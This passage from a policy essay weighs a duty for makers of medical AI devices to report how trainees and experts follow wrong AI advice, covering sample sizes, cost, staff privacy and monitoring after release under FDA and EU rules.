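The main argument for a duty is that a hospital can rarely find the problem alone. It sees too few errors in any one cohort, and once everyone has the tool, it no longer knows how well they would do without it. The maker could run a proper test before release, but has little commercial reason to publish a figure showing that its product misleads trainees, particularly if competitors publish nothing. A duty on all makers would remove the disadvantage of publishing alone. It would also extend to users a principle that FDA already applies to patients, since the draft recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits demographic groups similarly.

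The figures could change how a hospital uses the tool. If trainees read scans alone at night, their accuracy when the AI's advice is wrong matters more than the average across all staff. The hospital might still buy the tool but have a specialist check the night readings in the morning.

#### Small samples

The most serious objection to reporting by group is that the groups would be too small to give reliable results. If novices make 30% of decisions, a subgroup accounts for 10% of patients and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, only three decisions in 1,000 would involve a novice, a patient from the subgroup and wrong advice. Estimating how often novices follow wrong advice for that subgroup, even with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, would take about 32,000 decisions in total. Published results for such small groups could make a safe tool look dangerous or a dangerous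 one look safe.

This is a strong argument against requiring every combination to be reported from routine records, but it is weaker against a designed study. If 30 novices each judged ten cases from the subgroup, all with deliberately wrong AI advice, they would make 300 decisions. Because one person's decisions tend to be similar (assuming a correlation, *ρ*, of 0.3), these would carry about as much information as 80 independent decisions, giving a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A similar group working without the AI would provide the baseline.

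Hospitals could also pool their results if they defined cohorts the same way. Analysts would have to compare users within each hospital before combining the figures. Otherwise, a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between novices and experts.

The choice of groups also affects whether reporting reveals differences. A rule requiring results by years of practice would probably have revealed none among the 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The evidence better supports comparing people still training in a task with people who have finished training.

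#### Cost

Reader studies are expensive, and there are many devices to test. *How to Test for Compliance* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist is cheap, but it can only confirm that the maker has provided a warning or an override button.

Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. Requiring a new experiment with several cohorts for each device would be a large change, and small companies would find it hardest to afford. Regulators could instead require it only where wrong advice can cause serious harm and the intended users differ widely in training. The EU would not need a new principle for this, because Article 14 already ties oversight measures to a system's risks. Leaving the testing to buyers would mean that many hospitals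 had to repeat the same test.

#### Privacy and the labelling of workers

A record of which staff followed which wrong AI suggestions is close to a personnel file. In a department with two trainees, an average for "trainees" reveals almost as much as naming them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU's amendment makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems. That may help providers who need data on patients' ethnicity, but it doesn't remove the risk to staff.

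Employers might also use the results to judge their staff. They could stop novices from using a tool that helps them on average, or assume that a particular junior doctor is gullible because junior doctors as a group did badly. Staff who expected to be judged on overreliance might reject good advice in order to look independent, which would also harm patients.

Most of these risks come from monitoring employees at work, so a study with paid volunteers before release avoids much of the problem. The maker would publish figures for cohorts, never for individuals, and would report how often people rejected right advice as well as how often they accepted wrong advice. Labelling is harder to prevent, because an employer can misuse an accurate average however the researchers collected it. Publishing each cohort's results with and without the AI would help, because the comparison shows how much the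 tool itself lowered accuracy and gives the maker a reason to redesign it.

#### Monitoring after release

A test before release can't show whether users will still check the AI's output after two years of daily use. The AI may also have changed by then. FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that let makers update a device in agreed ways without a new submission, so the original results for trainees might describe a version that is no longer in use.

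Such monitoring would fit into both systems. Article 9 requires providers to assess new risks using data gathered after release. In September 2025 FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, and Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Ordinary logs would not be enough, because they usually record only whether a user agreed with the AI. A hospital could have a second person read a random sample of cases without the AI, and follow up those patients until the correct diagnosis was clear. Several hospitals could send their totals for each cohort to an independent body, which would see enough errors to detect a problem without needing anyone's name. This would be slower than a laboratory test and would miss problems in rare combinations of user and patient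 for years, but it is the only one of these methods that could show whether experienced users become less careful as they get used to a tool.
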